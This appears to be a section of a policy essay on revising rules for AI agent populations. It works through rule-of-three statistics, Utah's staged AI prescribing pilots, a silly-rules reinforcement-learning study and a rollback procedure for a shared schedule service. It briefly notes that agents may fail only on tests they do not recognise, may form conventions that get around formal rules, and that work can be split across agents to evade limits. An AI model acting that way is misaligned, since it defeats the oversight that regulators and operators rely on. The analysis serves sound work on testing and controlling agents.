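A norm that is too strict is harder to notice than one that is too loose, which causes incidents that somebody usually complains about. The strict norm mostly stops useful things from happening, and logs don't record requests that agents never sent. For example, the half of the schedule service's capacity that goes unused at night amounts to 180,000 requests between midnight and six, none of which appears as a failure.

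Small precautions can add up to a limit that nobody argued for. Suppose the companies cut the limit by 10 percent after every scare, never reverse a cut, and have one false alarm a month. Within a year, the limit falls from 50 to about 14.

Strict norms can also make activity harder to see. An operator whose agent needs 80 requests a minute could start a second agent and split the work, and both would appear to comply. The main message board in the Hugging Face incident likewise grew out of a task that its instructions made impossible. Törnberg warns that agents may develop informal conventions that get around the formal rules. Recorded violations may then fall while the people in charge lose track of what the agents are doing.

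The case for caution is stronger when people can't undo a mistake. Congestion on the schedule service soon passes, so the companies can try a higher limit on modest evidence. Nobody can recall a leaked customer list, so the companies would need stronger evidence before letting agents share customer details more freely.

### How much do 500 quiet cases prove?

Suppose agents have handled 500 cases under a relaxed norm without a single failure. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5 percent:

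(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 500 × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/500, or 0.6 percent. In general, after *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A rate of 0.6 percent would still mean 60 failures in every 10,000 cases.

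Copies of one model aren't independent, because they share blind spots. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always fail together). If *σ*² is the variance of a single case, the variance of the average over *n* cases is

(*σ*² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The average of *m* independent cases has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent cases that would carry about as much information:

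*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With 500 cases and a correlation of only 0.01, *m* is 500/5.99, or about 83. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/83, or about 3.6 percent, six times as high as before.

Running more copies hardly helps. However large *n* becomes, *m* never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is 100 here, so the bound never falls below 3 percent. Testing different models helps more:

| Cases without a failure | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound on failure rate |
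|---|---|---|
| 500 independent cases | 500 | 0.6% |
| 500 cases, 100 from each of five models | about 251 | about 1.2% |
| 500 cases from copies of one model | about 83 | about 3.6% |
| 5,000 cases from copies of one model | about 98 | about 3.1% |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.01 within each model and none between models. That is optimistic, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same errors.

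The 3.6 percent figure is approximate because the formula for *m* matches the spread of an average, while the chance of a clean record depends on how failures cluster. Suppose agents never fail under conditions that hold 5 percent of the time, and fail in about 17 percent of cases otherwise. If the whole trial takes place under one set of conditions, the correlation between cases is again 0.01 and the chance of a clean record is 5 percent, even though the average failure rate is 16 percent. With other patterns of clustering and the same correlation, the bound can be as low as 0.7 percent.

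Agents may well never fail a test they recognise, even if they fail elsewhere. Spreading 500 cases over different weeks, tasks and models is therefore more useful than collecting thousands in one afternoon.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah that lets its AI system issue new prescriptions for acne. The state ordinarily requires a licence to practise medicine. The pilot concerns one system rather than a population of agents, so it can't show how agents behave when they compete or copy one another. But it is a real case of a regulator relaxing a norm in stages, as described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

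| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | |

To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

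A first stage of 100 cases without serious harm would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 percent, and that rate is for the AI together with two physicians who can stop its mistakes. The rate of agreement is more informative, because it compares what the AI would have done alone with what the physicians would allow. But 100 prescriptions are also too few to measure agreement well. A system that physicians disagreed with 10 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of reaching the target.

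The second stage provides better evidence, because the AI acts before anyone checks. If 400 patients pass through it without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 0.75 percent. That figure assumes independent cases, but one system treats every patient, so the real uncertainty is larger. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second stage at roughly 500 further patients, which would lower the bound only slightly. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests may have revealed ordinary errors, but not how patients would use the app at home.

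In the third stage, sampling can miss rare failures. If two of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, a 10 percent sample has about a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some that the sample misses, but only after a patient has noticed something wrong.

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report pauses the AI's independent decisions and restores physician review of every case. The permission lasts at most 12 months unless the office extends it, so the ordinary rule returns by default.

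An earlier pilot uses Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* nevertheless kept the system in its first phase and did not relax the requirement that a licensed practitioner authorise every request, because the office needed more time to judge the system's performance.

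The office later made advancement harder. Doctronic's system could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs its own 250. This is sensible because a good record with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence about diabetes drugs. Similarly, an AI agent that has handled 250 routine requests well may have shown little about how it would handle urgent ones.

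In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed it. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

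That is a fair description of monthly sampling. Continuous review has drawbacks too, and the office's director, Zach Boyd, pointed to the state's shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. But when the office published its update on Doctronic, it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Regulators who want to weigh the burden of a strict norm against the protection it gives should measure both from the start.

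### Can a useless rule be worth keeping?

An experiment that predates language-model agents suggests some caution about repealing norms that seem pointless. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours on a grid. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. About 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for agents to learn which colour was poisonous.

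Some populations had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit the offender with a "punishing beam" gained 15 points, while the offender lost 35. If an agent hit an innocent one, the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. Others had the same taboo plus a silly rule against eating one kind of harmless berry. A third set of populations had no taboos.

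The populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Those with both taboos avoided it better than those with only the useful one. Köster and colleagues suggest that the silly rule gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. Once agents punished reliably, others learned to obey.

The extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. After that, it helped only by making punishment more accurate. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, but none of the populations with both rules did.

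Repealing the silly rule might spare the group some losses, because by late training the rule no longer made the group richer and every justified punishment still lost the group 20 points overall. But repeal might also bring back mistaken punishments, each of which lost the group 55 points. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because every population kept the same rules throughout. Researchers could test this by training populations under both taboos, removing the silly one from half of the populations, and then introducing new agents that had never practised under it.

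Practice at enforcement probably matters less on the schedule service, because a program that counts requests doesn't need to learn how to enforce a rule. The experiment also rewarded agents for punishing offenders, which many systems don't do. But in a 2019 model by Hadfield-Menell and others, silly rules that imposed little burden also helped groups survive doubts about enforcement, because members had more chances to see whether offenders got punished.

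Suppose the freight companies require a reference number on every request, and agents regularly report requests without one, but the numbers turn out to be useless. If the companies drop the requirement and all reports stop, they can't tell whether agents have stopped falsely marking requests as urgent or have stopped reporting. To find out, they could plant a few false "urgent" requests and see whether anyone reports them, without requiring a reference number on every request.

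### A procedure for the schedule service

The pieces of a revision procedure already exist in separate proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) calls for automated containment that can respond at the speed of AI systems, and for sandboxes to test how agents interact. Törnberg's proposed comparisons of matched populations follow the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that governments should evaluate reforms as experiments. Nobody has tested the following combination, and Törnberg warns that arrangements that work separately may have different effects together.

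| Part | On the schedule service | Source | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency tightening that expires | The service can cut everyone's limit for 72 hours | Cooperative AI Foundation for automatic containment; Utah for time limits | Whether expiry prevents needless restrictions from piling up |
| Relaxation by trial | Randomly chosen nights have a higher limit | Törnberg | Whether good conduct outlasts the trial |
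| Preview | Companies run a proposed rule on last month's logs | Rehm's fishery experiments | Whether previews lead to better rules |
| Fixed core | Ordinary votes can't remove appeals or logs | Artikis's protocols; Utah's exclusions | Which protections belong in the core |
| Appeal | Operators and customers can contest a change | Pitt and colleagues; Törnberg | Appeals by outsiders against a relaxation |
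| Rollback | The old limit returns if delays pass a set level | Utah's return to full review | Whether the old behaviour returns too |

Suppose the service slows badly one afternoon. It immediately cuts the limit from 50 to 30 and sends the operators the reason. After 72 hours the limit returns to 50, unless four of the five companies vote to keep the cut. People who want a lasting restriction have to argue for it. The companies should require new evidence for each renewal, or they may simply renew the cut every three days.

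Letting a restriction expire is riskier when the harm is irreversible. If agents had leaked customer details, nobody should restore their access just because three days had passed. In such cases the strict rule should be the default and the permission should expire, as in Utah.

To test a night limit of 100, the companies could toss a coin each evening to decide whether all twenty agents get a limit of 50 or 100, so that the nights form the matched groups. This would be better than raising the limit for ten agents and leaving the other ten at 50. Both groups use the same capacity, so the first group's extra requests might slow the second and make the higher limit look better than it is. Splitting the agents would also give some companies an advantage over their competitors.

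Each night counts as one observation, however many requests the agents send. After 14 nights without congestion at the higher limit of 100, the true share of congested nights could still be as high as 19 percent. That uncertainty may be acceptable when congestion means a short delay. But operators know about the trial and may restrain their agents until the higher limit becomes permanent, so the companies should keep checking for congestion afterwards.

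A preview takes fewer resources than a trial and can be run first. It is least reliable for large changes, because agents would have behaved differently under another rule. Rehm's ballots also showed that a preview can change votes by identifying who stands to lose.

The fixed core could contain the logs, the right to appeal, the total capacity and the customers' power to reject rules about what agents tell them. Utah has kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot so far, but its Office of AI Policy says that nothing is excluded forever and that it requires more evidence as the risk rises. The companies could likewise change the core through a slower constitutional vote.

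Appeals in the older software let a member contest its own punishment. Relaxing a norm calls for an appeal by people the change may harm. Utah's medical board played a similar role when it objected to the Doctronic pilot, although the AI office and the licensing division still made the decision. Customers of the freight companies should be able to request an independent review during a trial, since an objection after the final vote may come too late.

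The companies should agree before the trial begins on what would trigger a rollback. They could end a night's trial if the service leaves more than 1 percent of requests unanswered for ten minutes. Keeping every version of the rules in machine-readable form, as Törnberg's journal does, would let the service restore the earlier limit exactly.

Someone also needs the power to reverse the change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can reverse a change across its own system. The freight companies would have to give the service that power by contract beforehand. On the open internet, nobody could apply this procedure to every agent.

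Restoring a rule doesn't necessarily restore the behaviour that went with it. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the day-care centres withdrew the fine. Operators can reload an agent's old instructions, but by then they may have promised customers faster answers that depend on the higher limit. The companies should keep the trial short and tell operators not to sell anything that relies on it.
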